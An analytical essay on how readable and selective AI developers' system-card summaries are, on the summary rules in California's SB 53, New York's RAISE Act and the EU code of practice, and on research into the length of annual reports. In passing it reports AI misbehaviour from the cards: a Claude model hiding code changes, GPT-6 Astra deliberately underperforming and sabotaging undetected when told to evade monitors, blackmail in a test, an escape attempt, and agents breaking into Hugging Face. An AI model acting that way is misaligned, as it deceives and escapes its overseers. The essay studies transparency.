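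The passage has 81 words, almost no technical terms, and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 13 if numbers are counted as they are read aloud. Anthropic also gives the number of the card section that contains the full account. But a hurried reader could mistake 96.2% for the rate at which the model hides its changes, a rate the passage does not give. Anthropic also does not make clear whether the "Claude" that hid the changes was Sonnet 5.5 or another model.

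The second gap affects how much readers can conclude from the result. In its May entry for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described a similar test in about 350 words and warned that the model under test had not produced the sessions it was summarising. A model might be more willing to report faults in work that isn't its own. The warning would also apply to Sonnet 5.5 if the testers used another model's records.

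One finding that changes between the card and the Hub is about whether Claude Opus 5.5, the larger model in the same family, could take over Anthropic's own AI research. The table also includes two versions of a sentence about the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5, an older model.

| Passage | Where | Words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and AI research | Card's executive summary | 51 | 17.7 |
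| Opus 5.5 and AI research | Hub | 111 | 16.2 |
| Sonnet 5 and alignment risk | Card's executive summary | 14 | 10.1 |
| Sonnet 5 and alignment risk | Hub | 21 | 9.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 and hidden code changes | Hub | 81 | 13.1 |

In both pairs the rewritten version is longer and scores only slightly better, though the samples are small. The Hub version of the Opus 5.5 passage is more informative because it adds a test based on real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, while Anthropic would expect 85% from a model able to replace its research staff. A lay reader can see from those two numbers how far the company thinks the model is from that level. The card's executive summary gives neither number, and refers only to "external testing" where the Hub names METR.

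Some of the rewording also helps. An "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the card becomes a doubling in the pace of progress "attributable to AI" on the Hub. But Anthropic also writes there that the model does not cross "the RSP capability threshold", which newcomers will understand only if they have read the introduction to that part of the entry, where RSP is spelled out as Responsible Scaling Policy. The card attributes the finding on pace to "our internal measures". On the Hub, this becomes "We have not observed", so readers lose the hint that outsiders can't check the finding.

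The change to the Sonnet 5 sentence is worse. In the card, Anthropic wrote that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". On the Hub, it explains alignment risk and keeps "very low" but drops the comparison. It made the same kind of cut in the executive summary for Fable 5. Seven or eight more words would have fixed either one.

The explanation Anthropic added is too broad. It defines alignment risk as the risk that a model "behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend", but the rating concerns catastrophic harm from such behaviour. Unintended behaviour is common, and Anthropic reports many examples on the Hub. Someone who reads only the definition could take the rating to mean that Claude hardly ever misbehaves. In the newer entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, Anthropic follows the definition with a sentence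 about catastrophic harm, which largely solves the problem.

For readers who haven't seen earlier cards, Anthropic explains the change in its risk rating more clearly on the Hub than in the card. In the Opus 5.5 card's executive summary, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" that the risk is low. On the Hub, it says it raised the rating from very low to low in August 2026 because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

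### Which results Anthropic selects

Each Hub entry covers only a few of the tests in its card, and the selection varies by model. Anthropic calls these tests "key safety evaluations" but doesn't explain how it picks them. The table shows what Anthropic selected for some recent models and something important it left out of each entry.

| Model | Tests described on the Hub | Left out of the entry |
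|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Elections, harmful coding and computer tasks, prompt injection | Worse results than its predecessor in weapons conversations through the API |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty | Cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 5, and the filters added because of them |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating, attempts to leave a sandbox | The lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared |
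| Claude Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm, prompt injection, honesty | Slightly worse misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Attacks on its cyber filters | A low score in long self-harm conversations without standing instructions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finding known software flaws | Anthropic's view that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released |

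A school choosing an inexpensive model for pupils might want to know how each candidate handles self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic's plain-language page covers eating disorders under Opus 5.5 and self-harm under Fable 5.1, but neither under Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, the cheaper models the school is most likely to buy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic found remaining weaknesses in Haiku 5.5 on both subjects and advised API developers to add their own safeguards. In this case, the short news article would be more useful to the school than Anthropic's page.

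Anthropic's presentation of the Fable 5 figures is harder to defend. In long self-harm conversations, Fable 5 scored 96% on Anthropic's website and 58% without the website's instructions. On the Hub, Anthropic reports the 96% only in the entry for Sonnet 5, as a comparison, and omits the 58% from both models' entries.

The weakest result in the Opus 5.5 card is also in another model's entry. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of 61 malicious coding requests, a figure that appears under Haiku 5.5, which refused 84.3%. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic had reported 95.24% for Opus 4.8 on a test with the same number of requests. If the requests and the grading stayed the same, the share of malicious requests that were not refused roughly quadrupled in four months, from under 5% to 19%. Readers could not see this from the Opus 5.5 entry.

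The figures for harmful computer tasks show a similar pattern. The Hub entry for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives a refusal rate of 88.39%, which is exactly 99 tasks out of 112. The Haiku 5.5 entry describes a test of 112 tasks on the same three subjects, in which Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%, or about 89 tasks. The two tests appear to be the same, so Opus 5.5 probably refuses harmful computer tasks less often than Opus 4.5 did ten months earlier. However, the company may have changed some of the tasks, and the test leaves out the extra filters Anthropic applies in its products. A reader would notice the possible decline only by comparing the entries for two other models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

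According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison. A customer would want to know both sides of this trade-off, because either one alone gives a lopsided picture.

Anthropic's choices about what to include in its Hub entries don't always flatter its models. The Sonnet 5.5 entry omits a good result reported in *Anthropic lança Claude Sonnet 5.5, até 30% mais barato* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, which says the model came close to Opus 5.5 in how rarely it tries to leave its sandbox. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), states that the model's cyber skills made new filters necessary. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026) adds that the older Sonnet 5 takes over the riskier cyber requests. Leaving this out of the Hub entry hides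 little, but a security firm that relied on the entry would be surprised to get answers from an older model.

Anthropic also includes many unwelcome results. It reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers than Sonnet 5 on factual questions and more often yielded to pressure to say something it believed to be false. Opus 5.5 sometimes commented on whether a user's waist was slim enough for modelling, and Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way to cope. A parent would learn more from these specific descriptions in ordinary words than from a phrase like "some regressions".

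### Comparing numbers from different entries

The different selections can also mislead readers who compare models. A reader comparing the models' resistance to prompt injection will find 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, but these figures come from different tests and don't show that Fable is a hundred times safer. The 7.1% is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark that covers coding, other software tools and computer use. The 0.07% is the share of single attempts that succeeded against Fable in a test limited to computer use, with an automated attacker that adapts to the model.

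Haiku 5.5 was also tested against an automated attacker, and less than 0.1% of attempts succeeded. So the two models are about equally resistant on the more similar tests. Anthropic explains each measure properly in its own entry, but visitors see one entry at a time and would have to notice the difference in method on their own. A single table with the same six or seven tests for every model would prevent this, and Anthropic could still use the rest of each entry for whatever is new.

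Copying has introduced mistakes as well. Anthropic begins the "Agentic Coding" section of the Fable 5.1 entry with a result for "both scenarios" that is unrelated to coding. The same sentence appears in the Mythos 5 entry, where the scenarios are two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. In the Opus 4.8 entry, Anthropic calls a fall from 27.6% to 3.7% a "five-fold improvement", although it is more than sevenfold. It attributes the results in the Sonnet 5 entry to the Claude 4.8 card, and in the Opus 4.5 entry it compares the model with itself.

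Most of these slips would not mislead anyone for long, but they suggest that nobody checks the entries as carefully as the cards, even though more people are likely to read the entries. Anthropic has also stopped listing a few useful facts. The July entry for Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which it knows little about the world), but the entries for the five models since then do not.

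### OpenAI's overview and the reporters who used it

OpenAI defines the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in plain language near the top of its overview. GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach that level, which OpenAI says means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's sentence has 34 words and scores at grade 17.8. A sentence near the end of the page is half as long and scores 17.4. In it, OpenAI says Astra achieves "a Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely without refusing harmless ones. An attentive newcomer can follow the longer sentence, but to understand the shorter one they would need to know that "Pareto improvement" is an economics term for a change that makes something better and nothing worse.

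The definition seems to have reached the news. On the day of the release, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained "critical" in very similar terms, including the well-protected systems and the absence of step-by-step human guidance. Axios wrote that the model can "potentially" do this, which reasonably shortens OpenAI's condition about tools and access.

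The overview gives few figures. The main one comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the seven points report improvements, but OpenAI gave the worst result its own numbered point, under a heading that says Astra's monitorability has decreased. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could do badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

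OpenAI's summary of this finding includes the phrase "under adversarial conditions", and the next sentence explains that testers had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quoted the first sentence and reported the second, so its readers got the finding and the condition together. One article can't prove that the wording made the difference, but research on press releases would lead one to expect this result. Coverage of Anthropic's blackmail passage, which gives the key condition a paragraph after the 84% figure, was worse at keeping the two together.

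In the overview, OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation and universal monitoring in response to the model's cyber skill. In the body of the card, it also attributes the strict controls on training and evaluation to "the Hugging Face incident". METR reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, during a cyber evaluation. The overview doesn't mention the incident, so someone who reads only that part won't learn that earlier controls had failed.

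The two copies of the overview also no longer match. In the card, the point about better alignment ends with a sentence directing readers to the limits of the tests, including that a model may detect that it is being tested. The separate web page lacks that sentence, so people who read only that page miss the warning. OpenAI probably added the sentence to the card on 9 September, when it expanded the card's discussion of those limits.

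### Other developers and the missing test

Google's short card for Gemini 4 Argon serves a similar purpose to these pages, since the detail is in a separate safety report. But the card mostly states conclusions, whereas Anthropic would give a score on the Hub and explain the test. Meta's early cards for ordinary users explained products, which are easier to describe than the dangers of a frontier model.

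On their pages, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions testing the text with lay readers. A test would be cheap. Anthropic could show fifty people without technical training the passage on hidden code changes, then ask them what happened 96.2% of the time, whether Sonnet 5.5 was the model that hid the changes, and whether they would check its work after reading the passage. If many answered that the model hides its changes 96.2% of the time, Anthropic would know to rewrite the sentence containing that figure.

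## Summaries required by law and the use policymakers make of system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their plain-language pages by choice and decide what goes on them, but some other summaries are now required by law. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. New York's law will impose the same duty from 1 January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice contains a weaker version. None of the three texts requires the summaries to be short or written in plain language.

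### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a "transparency report" when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact them, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

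Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under their own published framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow the framework

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

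A developer complies automatically if it puts this information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Legislators did not define "summary", limit its length or require plain language. Their only rule on presentation is that the developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the report on its website. That rule might have helped Willison, who in 2025 could not find a web page introducing the Claude Opus 4 card. It is less useful to someone who has already opened a 300-page card, because the developer does not have to mark which pages are the required summary.

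The legislators did require a "short and plain statement" elsewhere in the same law, in reports of safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They wrote in the law's opening findings that mandatory reporting was needed to inform "the government and the public", but they required plain wording for officials, who need it less than the public does.

The law also has little to do with how long the cards have become. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would make transparency practices such as its detailed system cards mandatory, but the law requires only part of what a card contains. It requires little or nothing in the Claude Fable 5 card's chapters on capability benchmarks, model welfare, and safeguards and harmlessness, which take up 108 of the 317 pages. A parent gains almost nothing from the legal summary, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does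 not cover a chatbot that handles one teenager's self-harm badly.

A different rule, which bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, could do more to improve summaries. It makes an exception for statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The wrong risk rating in the Fable 5 summary would be weak evidence of a violation, because it overstated the danger and Anthropic corrected it.

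The corrected sentence is a harder case because it is true but leaves out the card's unfavourable comparison with earlier models. The law has no express rule about omissions from a summary, and a company could argue that the full wording was in the same document. If that defence succeeded, a long card would protect a developer from faults in its summary. Developers must describe what kind of information they redact from these documents and why, but they need not disclose what they leave out of a summary.

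### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a version close to California's law. It has the same seven basic items and four summaries, and it also allows them to be put in a system card. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two states require identical transparency reports.

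New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and includes a section on rulemaking. If that rulemaking power extends far enough, New York could later set the format of summaries without passing another law.

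Both states will also produce yearly reports for legislators. From January 2028, New York's office must send its report to the governor, legislative leaders, and the heads of two technology committees. The report will cover safety incidents, suggested changes to the law and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, which could include an explanation of new system cards. California's report, due from January 2027, is limited to anonymised information about incidents. Legislators who wait for either report could be a year behind, and Anthropic published three system cards in the summer of 2026 alone.

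### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet those duties by signing a voluntary code. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, which largely overlaps with catastrophic risk.

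Signatories must give a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. In it they justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

The public is entitled only to a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but signatories may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model.

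thezvi asked what result would have pushed Claude Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. A signatory would have to tell the AI Office something close to that, because it must say when its justification would fail, but it would not have to tell the public.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Voluntary |
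| What the public summary covers | Risk assessments, results, role of outside evaluators, other steps under the framework | Same as California | High-level results and safeguards, only where needed to manage systemic risk |
| Length | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Plain language | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Placement | Conspicuous on the developer's website, but may be inside a system card | Same as California | A website is given as an example |
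| Intended reader | Government and the public, according to the findings | Same as California | Not stated for the public version |

None of the three specifies the language of the summary either, which matters most in Europe, where most people's first language is not English. The code is official only in English, though one website that reproduces it offers machine translations. California requires developers to list the languages their models support, but not to publish the report in any of them except, presumably, English.

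Long reports are less of a problem for the AI Office than for a legislator with only a few minutes, who would be better served by a good one-page summary. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each sent two reports a year as long as the Fable 5 card, one person could read all 30 in about 160 hours, or four working weeks. Checking the evidence would take far longer. The drafters recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and hiring more technical experts.

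### The first compliance documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December, covering weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Both describe how the company manages risk in general, while the findings for a particular model are in its system card.

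OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. In California it is the full framework that the law requires, while in Europe it is the public summary of a longer one. This suggests how loosely "summary" can be understood when nobody defines it.

The document looks hard for newcomers to read. The sentence that explains its European role has 50 words, four different abbreviations and the number of an EU regulation. A hand count that leaves out the regulation number gives the sentence a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 29, well beyond any year of formal education. Legal language is hard to avoid when describing legal status, so this sentence may not represent the rest of the document.

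The model-by-model findings are easier to find, at least in outline. The Fable 5 card covers catastrophic risk in its two-page executive summary and again in a 42-page chapter. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber level near the top of an overview of about 850 words, but the full assessment begins on page 71, under the heading "Preparedness". A lay reader could find the short version in either card, but probably would not know to look under "Preparedness" for the full one.

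Both companies included these short accounts by choice, and a competitor could legally leave them out. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Its similar proposal for a federal law would require system cards that summarise tests, results and safeguards, but it calls for "flexible, lightweight requirements" and does not mention lay readers.

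### What lawmakers seem to rely on

The findings at the start of SB 53 give some evidence of what information legislators had. They wrote that large developers had made it standard practice to publish their risk frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Someone must have compared the documents to reach that view. The findings cite a report on frontier AI policy that the governor commissioned and testimony at legislative hearings, but no system cards or news stories. New York's legislators later adopted the same passage almost word for word.

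This suggests that experts and witnesses did much of the reading for lawmakers. Committee staff also condense material. Their analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly summarises the bill and lists its supporters, including Anthropic, and its opponents. The staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. If professional advocates struggle to keep up with changes to a bill far shorter than the Fable 5 card, few legislators are likely to be reading the card itself.

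International reports have a similar role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote to inform governments, says it has become common for developers to publish test results in a model or system card, "along with basic details" about the model. That description is fair, but an official who knew the cards only from it would probably not expect one to be 300 pages long.

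Another intermediary, the Future of Life Institute, grades developers from A+ to F, which gives readers an alternative to reading the cards. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and placed it first in five of six areas, partly for its "relatively strong transparency". OpenAI led in risk assessment, where longer cards might be most expected to help, partly because it had a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic's cards were by then several times longer than OpenAI's. However, the grades cover far more than the cards, and the index is more than 100 pages long.

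Officials also quote individual findings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they have read the card. An official who cites the 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, or the email that Claude Mythos Preview sent to a researcher in a park, could have learned of it from the card, a news report or an aide's note. Mistakes are more revealing than accurate descriptions. An official who claims that nobody told Mythos Preview to escape must have relied on a faulty account, since the testers had asked it to. An accurate description could come from the card or from the press, since Fortune also reported the conditions of the blackmail test correctly. A page number in a letter or committee report would be better evidence, as would the briefing notes that staff prepare before a hearing.

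### A model card for policymakers

Brooks, Huang and Mace designed a "policy model card" specifically for these readers. In a paper that the Aspen Strategy Group published in December 2024, they propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draw up a template, which the chief AI officer of each federal agency would then adapt to that agency's needs. Congress could authorise NIST's work in the annual defence bill, or the president could order it.

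Companies would fill in the cards voluntarily. NIST would publicly recognise those that did, and an agency could refuse to buy AI from a company that had not completed a card. Writers would avoid jargon and prefer terms defined in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the template would now need a different vocabulary.

The card would have six parts, which the table applies to GPT-6 Astra. A policymaker would want to know four things OpenAI reported about this model. It was OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, its reasoning had become harder to monitor, its rate of serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work had halved, and OpenAI had tightened its controls after an incident at the software company Hugging Face.

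| Part of the policy card | Likely content for GPT-6 Astra | Findings it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General help with coding, research and office work | None |
| Data provenance | Sources, dates and processing of the training data | None |
| Performance metrics, before and after release | Scores for accuracy, robustness and fairness | Perhaps the cyber level, if OpenAI added cyber tests |
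| Known limitations, risks or biases | Whatever OpenAI chose to include | Possibly all four |
| Societal implications | Effects on, for example, banks and hospitals | Possible consequences of the cyber skill |
| International competitors | Comparison with similar foreign models | None |

Nearly everything depends on the fourth part, which Brooks and colleagues describe as a section that "allows for" developers to add context, risks or limitations. A developer could fill it with a warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes. A useful entry would not need much space:

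"With the right tools and access, this model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When testers told it to evade its monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. In simulated coding work, it triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the previous model."

That is 57 words at about a grade 12 reading level, and it covers three of the four findings. A fourth sentence could cover the Hugging Face incident.

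The template suits older, narrower models better. Accuracy, precision and recall are good measures for a model that sorts loan applications, but they are of little use for assessing a general-purpose model that can attack computer networks. A statement of purpose is also not very informative when customers can use the model for almost anything. The comparison with foreign models would interest many legislators, but it involves a company judging its rivals, and Campsie and colleagues found that even American developers often run different tests.

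The policy card's six parts do not specifically cover safeguards, regressions, outside testing or the developer's reasons for releasing the model, all of which are important. California's list covers outside testing better. It might also have covered the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because developers must disclose general restrictions on a model's use, although a company could argue that deliberately weaker answers are not a restriction. The policy card covers everyday harm better, since poor results on self-harm or eating disorders would belong under known limitations. A template that combined the two lists would serve legislators better than either one.

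If every agency adapts the template, a company that sells to ten agencies might have to maintain ten versions of each card. That could lead to errors, since Anthropic already makes copying mistakes with one set of entries on its Transparency Hub.

Brooks and colleagues use a case to show that missing facts can do more harm than jargon. In 2023 a researcher reported child sexual abuse material in data from LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge collections of images with captions. In September 2024, people downloaded one model trained on LAION data more than a million times, but the only warning on its card was of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". The card left out a finding that any legislator would understand, which was that LAION's filter had correctly tagged only 4 of 12 harmful items in a check of 3,000 pairs of images and captions.

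However, their own short account of the case seems to contain an error. They say LAION developed and checked this filter after the 2023 study, but the LAION page they cite is dated August 2021. The check also concerned a collection of 400 million pairs, while the model's name suggests that its developers trained it on a later collection of about two billion. The figure may therefore not describe that model's training data. Policymakers would be unlikely to notice either problem, which is a good reason for a policy card to link each claim to its source.

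### NIST's draft standard

NIST has since worked on documentation for a different audience. In September 2025, a consortium it runs produced a "zero draft", an early proposal for a standard on documenting AI datasets and models. Workshops and small writing teams prepare such drafts, which then go to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The draft has separate templates for datasets and models, and appendices break the headings down in much more detail.

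In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, NIST researchers Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) wanted documentation to help engineers reuse models built by others. They found about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, and roughly a third had no documentation file. They downloaded 1.6 million files from the rest and compared the files' headings and vocabulary with the draft templates.

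In one comparison, a heading counts as a match if at least a quarter of it overlaps with a heading in the template, and a card passes if it has one match. Bajcsy and Keyrouz call this "the lowest bar for compliance". This test makes it easy to check over a million documents, but a card can pass without disclosing anything a policymaker could use. In a sample of 16 cards, they saw no link between how elaborate the headings were and how often people downloaded the model. Wu and colleagues found that popular models tend to have longer cards, but the two findings are compatible because 16 cards is a small sample and a long card can have simple headings.

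The researchers also want to keep the templates up to date by drawing on the documentation of the most downloaded and most liked models, which would stop the standard from falling years behind the technology. But they use "best practices" to mean whatever is common among the people who share models. Legislators rarely download or like models, so templates updated this way would follow engineers' habits and could continue to omit the questions that legislators ask.

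## Company annual reports: research on length and plain English

California's rules on AI risk summaries took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how a legal duty changes what readers learn. Research on company reports goes back much further. Most companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. Like a system card, the report is written by the organisation it describes. These reports average roughly 200 pages, according to *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures*, a 2025 conference paper.

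Investors also find out fairly soon how the company did, which readers of system cards can rarely do. Researchers can therefore compare a report with the company's later profits, share price and sometimes bankruptcy. The University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries* contains data on each filing of this type from 1993 to 2024.

### Harder reports and weaker profits

Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, carried out the first large study of how hard these reports are to read. He used software to score 55,719 reports from 1994 to 2004, after deleting the tables and headings. His main measure, the Fog index, is a relative of the Flesch-Kincaid grade and estimates how many years of education a reader needs:

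Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The annual reports in Li's sample had an average Fog index of 19.4. A report gets that score if its sentences average 25 words and 23.5% of its words are long, since 0.4 × (25 + 23.5) = 19.4. A text that scores 18 or more is usually considered unreadable. Editorials in the Wall Street Journal averaged 15.2. The reports averaged about 31,000 words, almost the same length as the system cards that Campsie and colleagues counted.

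Li tested whether managers write obscurely when they have something to hide. Loss-making companies wrote harder reports than profitable ones, but the gap was only 0.16 points after he allowed for size, industry and other differences. The middle half of the reports ranged from 18.44 to 20.16, so the score is almost no help in telling whether a particular company lost money. He also called the gap in length small, but at 0.184 on his logarithmic scale, it means that loss-making companies wrote about 20% more words.

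Li found a stronger link with how long profits last. Among profitable companies, a rise in Fog from 18.44 to 20.16 went with about $5 less of every extra $100 of profit carrying over into the next year, and $7 less into the year after. This was about as large as the effect of accruals (roughly, profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash), which accounting researchers already treated as a warning sign. Longer reports showed the same pattern. But he found no such link for losses, and neither the score nor the length predicted share prices over the following four years. He conceded that what managers gain from complex reports "remains a puzzle".

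Bad news may take more explaining. Li tried to rule this out by looking at managers who held many unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from a high share price. The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at their companies, which fits deliberate obscurity but does not prove it. Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, later attributed most of the link between readability and profit to how many numbers the managers' discussion section contains. This weakens the case that managers hide bad news behind long words and sentences, though they could still hide it by leaving numbers out. The review *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* notes that researchers generally struggle to separate hard language from hard subject matter.

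System cards pose the same difficulty, because an account of how a model might cheat on a test will be harder to read than a list of supported languages, whatever the developer's motives. In the Fable 5 executive summary, mild words and missing comparisons caused most of the trouble, and neither Fog nor Flesch-Kincaid detects them.

### File size as a measure

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, rejected the Fog index for business writing. They found that most of the long words in annual reports are ordinary business terms that investors understand, such as "company", "operations" and "management". If such words make up 5 of the 23.5 percentage points in the example above, they add 2 points to the Fog score, about the difference that Li gives between Reader's Digest and Time magazine. Sentence length is a sounder measure in principle, but software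 has trouble finding where sentences end in financial documents.

The formula has the opposite fault with system cards, where "weights", "token" and "sandbox" all count as easy words.

Loughran and McDonald proposed using file size instead, which requires no counting of words or sentences. Quartz's *The fatter a company’s annual report, the shakier its stock price* reports that they studied more than 66,000 filings since 1994. Larger reports were followed by more volatile share prices, earnings that differed more from expectations, and more disagreement among professional analysts about the company's prospects. These links remained after controlling for other variables, and Loughran and McDonald doubted that company complexity alone explained them. They have since developed a separate measure of complexity, for use alongside file size, in *Measuring Firm Complexity*.

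They define readability as effective communication of the information needed to value a company, so they judged it by how well the market as a whole foresaw what came next, without questioning any readers. An investor might understand every page of a long report and still be unsure about the company because its future is uncertain. They also wrote that they would not expect file size to work as a measure of readability for other kinds of document, such as news articles and press releases. It would probably work badly for system cards, since a PDF full of charts can be much larger than one with the same number of words and fewer charts.

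Loughran and McDonald's advice to the SEC may apply to system cards better than the measure does. They wanted the regulator to worry less about style and to urge companies to write concisely, but they thought a simple page limit would be a mistake. Companies include everything they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Loughran and McDonald wanted them to weigh that protection against the drawback of overloading readers.

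### Where the extra words came from

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined why annual reports had grown so much. They studied 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013, a period in which the median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. (NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that reports grew more than sixfold between 1995 and 2014. Presumably it counts something other than words of prose.)

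The three researchers sorted the text by subject using software that groups words which tend to occur together. They settled on 150 topics, partly by asking research assistants to spot a word that did not belong in a topic's list. They took a correct answer as a sign that the topic made sense. The software then estimated how much of each report dealt with each topic.

Three topics grew far more than the rest, and each followed a new rule.

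| Topic | Rule behind it | Extra words in the median report | Share of words in boilerplate sentences | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value of assets | Accounting standard of 2006 | 4,317 | 36% | 6.2 |
| Internal controls | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, from 2004 | 2,216 | 87% | 4.3 |
| Risk factors | SEC requirement of 2005 | 2,093 | 29% | 1.3 |
| All topics unrelated to compliance | None | Not applicable | 23% | 18.9 |

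A boilerplate sentence here is one with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies in the same year.

Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth, but the figures in the table add up to about 8,600 words, roughly a third of the 27,000-word rise. Part of the gap comes from the use of medians, because a topic that fewer than half of all companies discuss has a median length of zero, however much those companies write about it. The new rules are the largest identifiable cause of the growth, but "virtually all" is hard to confirm from these numbers. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, likewise advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

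The timing of the increases is stronger evidence than the totals that the rules made reports longer. Companies wrote almost nothing on fair value before 2007, then thousands of words once the fair value standard applied. A comparison set of 16,038 annual reports from outside the United States had hardly any text on internal controls or risk factors, before or after the American rules. Regulators also shortened the text on internal controls. The median peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006 and fell to about 2,100 after a new standard let auditors combine two reports into one.

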